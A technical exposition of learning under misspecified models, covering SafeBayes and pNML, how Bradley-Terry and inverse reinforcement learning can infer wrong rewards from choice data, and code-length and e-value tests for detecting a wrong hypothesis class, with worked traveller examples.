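The SafeBayes algorithm, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses the power from the data.

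1. For each power on a grid, go through the cases in order and compute the posterior from the cases seen so far.
2. Calculate the expected log-loss on the next case for a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior.
3. Add up these losses and keep the power with the smallest total.

The random draw is essential because a hypothesis drawn at random has an expected loss at least as high as the best member's, whereas an averaged forecast can have a lower loss than the best member when its members disagree. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose the power by the averaged forecast's log-loss, they got a value close to 1 and no improvement.

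SafeBayes chose a power near 0.4 in the 50-feature experiment. To reach the same error, it needed about twice as many cases as in the comparison experiment with constant noise, as expected when half the cases carry little information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging. The chosen power also depends on the order of the cases, and de Heide and colleagues call the algorithm very slow.

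Results on real data are less dramatic. De Heide and colleagues predicted daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and nitrogen dioxide levels in London from the date and time. They compared SafeBayes with two standard Bayesian methods for regression with many features.

| Mean squared error | Horseshoe | Bayesian lasso | Lasso with SafeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperatures (°C²) | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
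| London nitrogen dioxide (ppm²) | 1169 | 1201 | 1142 |

SafeBayes reduced the lasso's error by 2% and 5%. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a 2013 thesis in which a related hybrid method did somewhat worse than standard Bayesian learning on most of several real datasets. They object that the thesis is not a fair test of SafeBayes, because the hybrid method also failed in their simulation. The evidence shows that the failure can be severe in principle, but not that it is common or large in practice.

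### Why the guarantee for pNML survives

These failures don't contradict the earlier bound for exchangeable data, because they concern selected hypotheses, posteriors and other measures of error. The bound limits the average excess log-loss of pNML's forecasts over the best member to the average of log K. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a similar result by Andrew Barron, which limits the total excess log-loss of Bayesian forecasts even when the class is wrong. In the regression experiment, this limit grows like 3 log *n*, or about 14 nats after 100 cases, apart from a constant. The forecasts stayed well within it, but their squared error was still high, because a low log-loss implies a low squared error only for a single hypothesis in the class, not for a mixture.

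The pNML bound is also uninformative when log K stays large, as it does with the classification rules. For a hard comparison, some rules with perfect records predict A and others predict B, so the class can fit either answer perfectly and the regret is one bit. For an easy comparison, all the bad rules predict the same option. Refitting with the other answer gives it a probability of only 1/(n+1), so the regret is close to zero. Average log K therefore stays near 0.6 bits no matter how much data arrives.

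The bound allows pNML an average log-loss of 0.72 + 0.6 = 1.32 bits, worse than the one bit of a fifty-fifty guess. pNML's actual loss is about 0.6 bits, lower than the best member's. The score also correctly separates the hard comparisons from the easy ones, but this does not help an agent that has already adopted one of the bad rules.

A learner that forecasts with one member of the class faces an additional cost, even when it does converge to the best one. Suppose it refits by maximum likelihood after each case and uses the result to forecast the next. For an exponential family with one parameter, the d_eff in the earlier formula is the true variance divided by the variance under the best member. Adding up the excess of d_eff/2n over all stages gives a total of about

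½ × (true variance / model variance) × log n.

A Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best member by about ½ log *n*. A Poisson model of counts with a mean of 4 also has a variance of 4. If the true variance is 12, then after 1,000 cases the excess loss is about 3.5 nats for the mixture and 10.4 for maximum-likelihood forecasts. *Following the Flattened Leader* (Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2010) studies such forecasts, and Grünwald and van Ommen cite it on the difference between forecasts inside and outside the class.

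The inverse of this ratio limits the safe power. In the Poisson example, the results of de Heide and colleagues imply that η̄ cannot exceed 1/3. For independent two-way choices, the probability determines the variance, so the ratio matters only where the best member gives the wrong probability for some pairs, as the overconfident Bradley-Terry model did.

### Which reward learners are exposed

A single Bradley-Terry model with a few fixed features is largely safe from this failure. If the developer limits the weights so that no two options differ in reward by more than *M*, the choice probabilities raised to any power up to e⁻ᴹ are concave functions of the weights. An argument like the one for convex classes then shows that the condition for a safe power holds, whatever the person's true choice process. With *d* weights and a smooth prior, the complexity term shrinks roughly like (*d*/*n*)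 log *n*. Maximum likelihood also converges to the best weights when *d* is fixed and the data determine the best weights, leaving only the approximation gap.

De Heide and colleagues prove a result for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, when the noise is misspecified but the model gets the average outcome for each input right. The result doesn't cover misspecified models of two-way choices, because the average outcome there is the choice probability, and a model that gets this right is not misspecified. They still suspect that the condition for a safe power often holds more generally.

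Their logistic regression simulation has the same limitation. A power of 1/8 gave a much lower log-loss than standard Bayesian learning, but the labels were fair coin flips regardless of the features, which a hypothesis with all weights at zero describes exactly. The gain came from pulling the weights more strongly towards zero, so it is not evidence about a wrong choice model.

Learners that select among many feature sets or reward structures are more exposed to this failure. Thirty optional features give 2³⁰ possible sets, about a billion. People also tend to agree on some comparisons and split on others, and a class that misrepresents this pattern has the kind of error that caused the failure in both constructions.

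A finite list of candidates limits how long a bad hypothesis can be preferred. Suppose there are 2³⁰ bad rules like those above, and naming each one takes 30 bits. By a rough calculation, one of them will have the shortest description until there are about 250 comparisons, after which the good rule will. With 2³⁰⁰ rules, this takes about ten times as many comparisons. Real feature sets overlap, so their errors are less independent and should do less harm than this count suggests.

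A reward model with a large final layer lies between these cases. With 4,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, d/n is 0.4, so log K is not small on average and the pNML bound is loose, even though the developer did not explicitly choose among feature sets.

When a developer compares feature sets, the scoring method matters. In Grünwald and van Ommen's ridge regressions, cross-validation with squared error worked well for choosing the power, but cross-validation with the log-loss of the averaged forecast failed. For a reward learner, the analogue of the squared-error test is to fit one reward function per feature set and score it on held-out choices, because an agent will act on that function and not on a mixture.

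## Whether predicting choices well means learning the right reward

Held-out choices can be used to test how well a reward function predicts what a person will pick. But an agent needs the reward for other purposes, such as deciding which of two improvements to buy when the person has never compared them. A reward function can predict every recorded type of choice perfectly and still get such a decision wrong, even when the learner has found the best member of its class and the approximation gap is zero.

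### One traveller with two scales

Suppose a traveller chooses between trains and, on other occasions, between hotel rooms. The traveller values a direct train 1 unit of reward more than a slow one, and a quiet room 1.5 units more than a noisy one. The traveller knows the railway well and chooses trains consistently, but hotel descriptions are vague, so the room choices are less consistent. In this example, the log-odds of a choice (the input to σ in the Bradley-Terry formula) are 2 times the reward gap for trains and 0.5 times the gap for rooms. The learner fits one reward weight for direct trains and one for quiet rooms, and assumes a factor of 1 in both domains.

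| Upgrade | True gain | Factor in the traveller's choices | Chance of choosing the upgrade | Gain the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct train | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Quiet room | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The class contains the process that generates comparisons within each domain, so the fit is exact and the gap is zero. After 1,000 comparisons in each domain, pNML's regret for one more comparison in either domain is 0.001 nats, and it falls towards zero as more comparisons are added. But an agent that can afford only one upgrade will buy the direct train, and the traveller will gain 1 unit instead of 1.5.

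If one factor applied to every choice, the error would be harmless, because it would scale all the gaps in reward equally. But Bradley-Terry infers the size of each gap only from how often the person picks the worse option, so it cannot distinguish a haphazard choice from a weak preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much reward inference depends on assumptions about how people make mistakes. It considers an observer who watches someone learn a task and assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best behaviour goes to zero. In general, the observer can then infer only which action the person prefers in each situation. The paper can bound the error in the inferred reward if the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. For a single choice between two options, this is the Bradley-Terry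 model.

This failure is compatible with theorems showing that Bradley-Terry learning recovers the true reward. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves such a theorem, but it defines the true reward as whichever one generates the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. The traveller's choices follow that formula within each domain, with gains of 2 and 0.75.

### The comparison that would expose the error

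The developer could ask the traveller to choose between a direct train with a noisy room and a slow train with a quiet room. The learner gives the direct train a probability of σ(2 − 0.75) = 0.78. But the traveller prefers the quiet room, and so picks the direct train less than half the time, whatever positive factor applies to mixed choices. With a factor of 1, the probability is 0.38, so the traveller would pick the direct train about 8 times in twenty such questions, while the learner would predict about 16.

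However, pNML's regret gives the developer no reason to ask the mixed question. With 1,000 comparisons in each domain, the regret for that question is about 0.002 nats, using the earlier expansion of K.

Detecting the error takes far less data than correcting it within the same class. If the developer adds mixed comparisons and refits, the 2,000 older comparisons still pull the weights towards 2 and 0.75. Maximum likelihood still ranks the direct train above the quiet room until the record contains about 820 mixed comparisons. With 1,000, the inferred gains are 1.23 and 1.30, which are in the right order but far too close together.

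A better question offers the traveller two options they value equally. Three trips by direct train are worth 3 units in total, and so are two nights in a quiet room. The reward gap is zero, so the factor no longer matters and the traveller picks each option half the time. The learner values the three trips at 6 and the two nights at 1.5, so it predicts that the traveller will pick the trips with probability 0.99.

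pNML can also give a proper warning if the class includes the uncertainty about the choice model. Suppose the developer lets the factors for trains, rooms and mixed choices be any positive numbers. The two gains can then be in either order, so the class can fit either answer to the mixed question perfectly. K is 2, and the regret is one bit. For comparisons within a domain the regret stays close to zero, so the developer still has to calculate it for the comparison on which the agent's decision depends.

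### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. They suppose that an observer can already predict the behaviour perfectly, so further observation has nothing to add. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. They give some extreme examples:

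- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as in minimum description length, does little to rule out the extreme pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, and a few more instructions convert that behaviour into one of the extreme pairs. The shortest program for an extreme pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

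A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a short instruction to the program. For example, a traveller who picks direct trains 88% of the time might like them, or might dislike them and tend to choose the worse option.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much longer to describe than the extreme ones. Its description would have to include every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Their results on simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the right pair a one-character name, so they assume a language in which basic operations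 such as negation are short.

A learner that fixes the Bradley-Terry model in advance avoids these extreme solutions only because it has assumed how rewards turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and regard them as unavoidable. They note that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions.

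Ambiguity remains even with much less exotic planners. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of choosing option *i* over option *j* are

attention × (reward of *i* − reward of *j*) + default,

where the default might be a habit of clicking on the first item. Any set of rewards fits any choice probabilities if the defaults are free. If all the defaults are zero, rewards that put each compared pair in the right order still fit, with attention making up the difference. The traveller is an example of this, with attention of 2 for trains and 0.5 for rooms. Because all these explanations have the same likelihood, a larger reward network or more passively collected comparisons cannot separate them.

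Economists have a similar problem when they study decisions that unfold over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. With |S| situations and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| rewards but only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, so identifying the rewards alone requires |S| restrictions. If researchers already know the reward, as in a game where a server earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing, they can use the choices to learn about beliefs instead.

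### Records that combine several people

Most preference data for language models come from many annotators, which adds further ambiguity. Suppose 70% of annotators gain 1 unit from answer A over answer B, and the other 30% lose 5 units. If each comparison goes to a random annotator, A is chosen 51.4% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit rates A 0.06 units above B, although annotators are on average 0.8 units worse off with A. The fit is again exact, and the regret shrinks with more data.

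*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can determine from choices which option has the higher average reward without information about the annotators. The result applies when there are at least two types of user and two options, and it holds for every choice model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards.

Rankings of three or more answers can reveal some differences between annotators that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if all the annotators were indifferent, but the complete rankings would show that B never comes first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mixture of annotator types requires rankings of at least three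 answers.

Annotators may also share a reward but differ in how carefully they choose. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common way to model this is to give each annotator a rationality parameter, which is larger for annotators whose choices follow the reward more closely. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead estimate the reward together with a factor that depends on the annotator's context, such as age or expertise.

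This works if the same annotators judge different kinds of question. Suppose a careful annotator and a hasty one agree on the values of the direct train and the quiet room, but the careful one has a factor of 2 and the hasty one a factor of 0.5. The careful annotator's log-odds are 2 for the train and 3 for the room, and the hasty one's are 0.5 and 0.75. Both pairs have a ratio of 1.5, so the relative gain is clear. If the careful annotator judges only trains and the hasty one only rooms, the record looks the same as the single traveller's, and the ratio cannot be recovered.

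Liu and colleagues treat an annotator's context as independent of the question and answers. Randomly assigning questions to annotators would make this true, but it would not help if everyone answers questions about trains more carefully than questions about rooms. They also need to know part of the factor in advance. Otherwise, multiplying every factor by some number and dividing the rewards by it would leave the predictions unchanged. A negative number would even reverse every preference implied by the rewards.

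Their method gives confidence intervals for the reward itself, whereas pNML's regret concerns only predicted choices. The information that the data provide about the reward is

I_rr − I_rf · I_ff⁻¹ · I_fr,

where I_rr is the information that would be available if the factors were known, I_ff is the information about the factors, and I_rf and I_fr measure how far the two overlap. The subtraction widens the intervals because some of the data go towards estimating the factors. For the traveller with two scales, it removes all the information about the relative gains. The method's theorems exclude such records by assumption, so no valid finite interval exists, and this is a far better warning than a regret close to zero.

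In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that their 95% intervals for the model's parameters contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time. The average interval length fell from 2.55 to 1.26. Because the simulated choices came from the same model, these results show that the calculation works when people choose as the model assumes, but not how the intervals perform under other kinds of misspecification.

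### Which wrong models inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's actions over time. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether the inferred reward must be correct depends on what it is for. Any reward that produces the right behaviour is enough to make a machine imitate someone, but a developer who wants to know the person's preferences needs the correct one.

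An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), gives exact conditions under which a wrong model of behaviour does no harm. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong factor, so the person must still be Boltzmann-rational. The person's actual factor may depend on their reward function, but it must be the same in every situation. If the inferred reward only has to identify the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions are the most probable.

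The traveller meets only the weaker standard. The learner correctly identifies taking both upgrades as the best policy, but it misranks the two policies that take only one upgrade. With a tight budget, the agent can choose only between those two.

Errors about how the person plans can be worse. Suppose a learner assumes that people value a reward one step later at 0.90 of its present value. Adding 90 to any reward function for entering a station lounge and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later would not change the learner's predictions, because the later penalty is worth 90 at the assumed discount factor. If the person's actual discount factor is 0.91, the penalty is worth 91, so the change lowers the value of each visit by 1. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 still does not affect the learner's predictions, but it lowers the value of each visit by 1,000 for an agent that plans with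 the person's actual discount factor, so that agent would almost always avoid the lounge.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate may not give similar rankings of policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. The paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, and actions affect what happens next, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment.

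The theorem covers the worst reward that fits, which a learner might not choose. A limit on the size of rewards would rule out an enormous reward for visiting a lounge. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to nearly opposite rewards. For example, suppose a person is almost indifferent to an upgrade. If the upgrade is worth 0.02 to them, they have a 50.5% chance of choosing it, and if it is worth −0.02, the chance is 49.5%. The divergence between these forecasts is only 0.0002 nats, yet they imply opposite preferences. Mistaking one for the other does little harm here because the gain or loss is so small. But the distance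 Skalse and Abate use ignores the overall size of rewards, so the mistake counts as the largest possible.

### When small errors in the human model stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion but start with another bad case. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is very close to the assumed model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, in every situation and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value.

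The construction makes the person strongly drawn to tiny ranges of actions around the ones in the dataset, but only under certain rewards. These ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence, yet they completely change which reward best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't work for two-way choices, because a small divergence between two forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome means that their probabilities are close.

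They then prove that the error stays under control if the log-probability of every action curves downwards, as a function of the reward parameters, by at least some positive amount *c*. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/*c*) × the divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true reward.

Improving the human model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error. But a Bradley-Terry model with more than one weight does not strictly meet the condition, because the probability of choosing one train over another does not depend on the weight for rooms.

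Hong and colleagues tested whether a learner with a more accurate model of human choices also infers a more accurate reward. They used grid mazes and Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated players underestimated randomness, were short-sighted, misjudged the engines, or were still learning the game. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 human players and gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy. In all these tests, smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the reward. However, each test had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, which excludes most of the ways different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

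Using a wrong model can still make reward inference worse. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired reward inference much more than the irrationalities did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one.

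These results disagree mostly because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, which excludes changes such as the lounge payments. Skalse and Abate criticize this assumption because most real problems violate it. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, since two tiny rewards can be close together and still imply opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues' bound can also be too loose to use. For a person with a discount rate of 0.91, a model with a rate of 0.90, five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound on the divergence is about 11 nats. A forecast that gave each action an equal chance would have a log-loss of only 1.6 nats.

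### From a log-loss bound to a reward bound

The condition on curvature is more useful as an average over the comparisons in the record. Let L(*w*) be the expected log-loss of Bradley-Terry with reward weights *w*, and suppose that L curves upwards by at least *c* in every direction. Any weights whose log-loss exceeds the best member's by some amount are then within a distance of √(2 × that amount / *c*) from the best member's weights. This applies both to the learned weights and to the true ones, so

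distance from learned to true weights ≤ √(2E/*c*) + √(2(D − G)/*c*).

Here E is the learned weights' excess log-loss over the best member, and G is the approximation gap. D is the divergence from the person's actual choices to Bradley-Terry's predictions under the true reward.

A log-loss guarantee for the learned weights limits only E. pNML's guarantee does not limit even E, because its forecasts need not come from a single set of weights. To limit the reward error, a developer must also assume that D is small, meaning that the choice model would predict well if it had the true reward. *c* must also not be too small, which requires comparisons that vary in every respect that matters to the agent.

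With equal numbers of train and room comparisons, *c* is about 0.05 for the traveller's record over the relevant range of weights. E and G are both zero, but D is 0.061 nats. The bound allows an error of about 1.5, and the actual error is 1.25. D would have to be below about 0.003 nats, roughly a twentieth of its actual value, for the bound to guarantee the right order for the two upgrades. Choice data alone cannot show whether D is this small, because calculating D requires the true reward.

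Questions that compare each answer with a common standard can supply the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer's reward has an average and a spread. Comparisons between answers alone cannot determine both, but the probabilities that an answer exceeds each of two fixed standards can.

Money could serve as the standard for the traveller. Suppose 10 euros are worth one unit of reward, and the developer offers each upgrade free and then for 10 euros. The log-odds of taking the direct train fall from 2 to 0, so its factor is 2 and its true gain is 2/2 = 1. The log-odds of taking the quiet room fall from 0.75 to 0.25, so its factor is 0.5 and its true gain is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. This works only if 10 euros are worth the same to the traveller in both domains and adding a price does not change how carefully the traveller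 chooses.

A weaker assumption can still limit the loss from a wrong choice. If the developer assumes only that both factors lie between 0.5 and 2, the direct train must be worth between 1 and 4 units, and the quiet room between 0.375 and 1.5. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that remain possible the feasible set, and recommend the choice that does best under the worst reward in that set. Here that is still the direct train, which is wrong for this traveller, but the developer now knows that the traveller can lose at most half a unit by taking it.

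## Whether code lengths can reveal that the class is wrong

If a wrong reward predicts every choice exactly, the error can't be detected from any record of those choices. But many wrong classes also predict choices badly, and then the record contains evidence of the error. The total code length of the record may reflect this evidence, but pNML's K doesn't, because K compares hypotheses that all share the error.

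The NML code length of a dataset *y* is

−log M(y) + log S,

where M(y) is again the maximized likelihood and log S is the regret, which is the same for every dataset. The first term is the log-loss of the best fit in hindsight, and it is large when even the best hypothesis predicts poorly.

Take the traveller who usually picks the fast train (A) on workdays and the slow one at weekends. Suppose the record covers 50 days of each kind, and the traveller picked A on 45 workdays and 5 weekend days.

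| Hypothesis class | Log-loss of the best fit (bits) | Regret (bits) | Total code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability for all days | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| One for workdays, one for weekends | 46.9 | 6.5 | 53.4 |

The class that separates the two kinds of day has the higher regret, as it did when pNML scored a single new choice, but its total code length is 50 bits shorter.

The evidence against the first class is that the second class encodes the traveller's choices in about half as many bits. The long code alone would not show that the first class is wrong, because the choices of someone who was indifferent between the trains every day would also take about 104 bits under that class, and no other class would do much better.

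A more flexible class does not necessarily give a shorter code length. Suppose a class has a separate probability for each of the 100 dates. Its best fit has no loss, but each date adds one bit of regret, so the total code length is 100 bits, the same as treating every choice as a fair coin flip.

### How much a saving proves

The no-hypercompression inequality can fail for the best member of a wrong class, but it always holds for the distribution that actually generates the data. This makes it usable as a test. Grünwald and Roos give it in this form: if the data come from P₀, then for any other code,

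P₀(the other code is at least *k* bits shorter than P₀'s own) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

A code designed for fair coin flips uses 100 bits to describe the traveller's choices. The class with two probabilities uses 53.4, a saving of more than 46 bits. If the choices were fair coin flips, the probability of saving 46 bits or more would be at most 2⁻⁴⁶, or about one in 70 trillion. An exact count gives a probability about forty times smaller than this bound.

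*A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (2018) points out that any rival code will do if the analyst chooses it before seeing the data, and that a better code makes the test more powerful. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes a version in which the rival is a file-compression program such as zip. If the rival saves enough bits, the original hypothesis is wrong, even if the rival is also false and captures the real cause only in part. For example, the traveller's employer might pay for the fast train, and the kind of day would then only be a proxy for who pays.

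A developer who tries many explanations has to add the bits needed to identify the chosen one to the code length. With 1,000 candidate ways of splitting the record in two, that takes about 10 bits. The split by kind of day would still save more than 36 bits.

*The statistical strength of nonlocality proofs* shows that if the rival is the true distribution, the expected saving is *n* times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the hypothesis under test. For this traveller the divergence is the approximation gap of 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits per choice, so 30 choices should save about 16 bits. A developer who does not know the two probabilities has to learn them from the record, which reduces the average saving to about 13 bits. According to the tutorial, a saving of 10 bits is enough to bring the probability below one in a thousand.

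### Testing every member of a class

Ruling out fair coin flips does not rule out the class with one probability for all days. Suppose a second traveller picks A on 45 of 50 workdays and 45 of 50 weekend days. The code with two probabilities again uses 53.4 bits and saves more than 46 bits compared with fair flips. But the simpler class describes this traveller well, with a 90% chance of A every day.

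The developer therefore needs a reference code for a composite hypothesis, meaning one with several members. A large saving against this reference must be improbable whichever member is true. NML can fail this requirement, even though it seems the natural choice. For two tosses of a coin, NML gives heads–tails and tails–heads a probability of 1/10 each. A rival code that allows only these two sequences can give each a probability of 1/2, which is five times NML's. If the inequality held for NML, one of these sequences could occur at most a fifth of the time, but a fair coin produces one half the time. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) gives the same warning about using code lengths to test composite models of networks.

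The remedy is to choose the reference with the rival in mind. The reverse information projection is, roughly, the weighted average of the class's members that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the rival. Grünwald and Roos report that, under very mild conditions, it makes the inequality hold for every member. In the two-toss example, the projection is the fair coin, because no other coin or average of coins gives the two mixed sequences as much probability. The ratio of the rival's probability to the fair coin's is 2 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match. A coin with a chance θ of heads gives different results with probability 2θ(1−θ), so the average ratio is

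2 × 2θ(1−θ) = 4θ(1−θ),

which is at most 1 for every coin.

A ratio with this property is an e-variable. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) defines an e-variable as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis being tested. Its observed value is an e-value, and large values are evidence against the hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, an e-value of 1,000 or more has a probability of at most 1/1,000 if the hypothesis is true. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023) describes a duality between reverse information projections and the best e-variables. The best e-variable for a given rival has the highest expected logarithm when the rival is true, so evidence against the hypothesis grows fastest.

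Turner and colleagues built their e-variables to test whether two streams of data have the same source, which is the developer's problem with workdays and weekends. The data arrive in blocks with observations from both streams. Suppose each block has one workday choice and one weekend choice, and under the rival, A has probability 0.9 on the workday and 0.1 at the weekend. The projection is again the fair coin.

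| Workday choice | Weekend choice | Probability under the rival | Probability under the fair coin | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| A | A | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| B | B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| B | A | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If the traveller picks A with the same probability θ on all days, the average e-value is 0.36 + 2.56θ(1−θ), which never exceeds 1. The test is therefore valid for every member of the class, and it remains valid even if the developer guesses the rival's probabilities badly. With 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, this traveller's choices would give an average of 0.96 bits of evidence per block instead of 1.06.

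The projection can be hard to compute for larger classes. The usual algorithm builds the average by adding one member at a time, and *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) notes that finding the next member can be difficult when the class has many dimensions or is not convex.

A cruder method needs no projection. *SLICE* (2026) describes a test that tracks a separate e-value for each member of the class and uses the smallest as the evidence against the whole class. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) similarly measures savings against a lower bound on the code lengths of a whole set of models. For the traveller's record, the e-value for a member can be the rival's probability divided by that member's. The smallest ratio belongs to the member that fits best in hindsight, so the developer can leave out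 the class's normalizer. Whichever member is true, the saving against the best fit is no larger than the saving against that member, so the inequality still applies. The saving is 100 − 53.4 = 46.6 bits for the first traveller's record and 46.9 − 53.4 = −6.5 bits for the second's, and the negative saving correctly counts as no evidence. The method is conservative, but for a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features it requires only an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. With a neural network, training may stop short of the best fit, and the shortfall would then look like evidence against the class.

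The same calculation can show that the choice model is wrong. Suppose the person with circular preferences chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 73 of 100 comparisons. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward, so its log-loss is 300 bits. A class with a separate probability for each pair has a total code length of about 264 bits. This 36-bit saving rules out every set of rewards in the Bradley-Terry class.

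The rival has to come from outside the class. A Bayesian average of the class's hypotheses may predict better than the best member in expectation, as it did in the regression experiments, but it can never give the observed data a higher likelihood than the hypothesis that fits them best in hindsight.

### Checking after every answer

Companies that learn rewards from choices usually keep collecting them, and a developer may want to check for misfit after each new choice. Ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

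E-values let the developer check the evidence repeatedly as data arrive. The developer multiplies the e-values of successive blocks, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null hypothesis is true. In the traveller example, the developer could update the product after every workday–weekend pair and stop as soon as it passes 1,000. If the traveller's habits did not depend on the day, the chance of this ever happening would be at most one in a thousand. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the product typically passes 1,000 after about ten pairs. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), tests based on e-values typically have somewhat less power than ordinary tests.

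NML itself is awkward to use this way because its probabilities depend on the planned length of the record. Grünwald and Roos calculate that it gives two initial heads a probability of 0.400 if the sequence ends there, but 0.397 if a third toss will follow. pNML doesn't have this problem when it forecasts each choice from the ones before it. With a separate probability for each kind of day, its forecasts for the traveller's 100 choices have a total log-loss of 53.4 bits, the same as NML's to one decimal place. So a developer can use pNML on a richer class as the rival, and refit the current class in hindsight after each answer. *SLICE* shows that Ville's inequality still applies when a test keeps only the smallest of the members' e-values, so this test also allows repeated looks.

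### A robot that learns less when the fit is poor

Another approach does without a rival class. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well its best hypothesis explained a person's input. Each hypothesis was a weighted sum of features, such as the distance of a cup from a table, which the robot treated as a cost. The model made the probability of a movement proportional to

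e^(−β × cost).

With β at zero, people move at random, and with a very large β they move almost perfectly. The robot inferred β together with the weights. Bobu and colleagues fixed the overall size of the weights because the data cannot otherwise separate it from β. If β came out low under every hypothesis, none of them explained the input well, which means that even the best one gave a long code.

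In their first study, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When participants had to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the features, the robot spread probability over all the hypotheses and put most of it on the lowest values of β.

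A second group of twelve people each pushed the moving arm once to correct it. The estimate of β compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way. A push larger than necessary suggests that the person wanted something else. The estimates were significantly higher when the features included what the person was correcting. Bobu and colleagues had told people what to correct, so they could use these cases to convert an estimate of β into a probability that the features explained a correction. The robot then changed its weights less when this probability was low.

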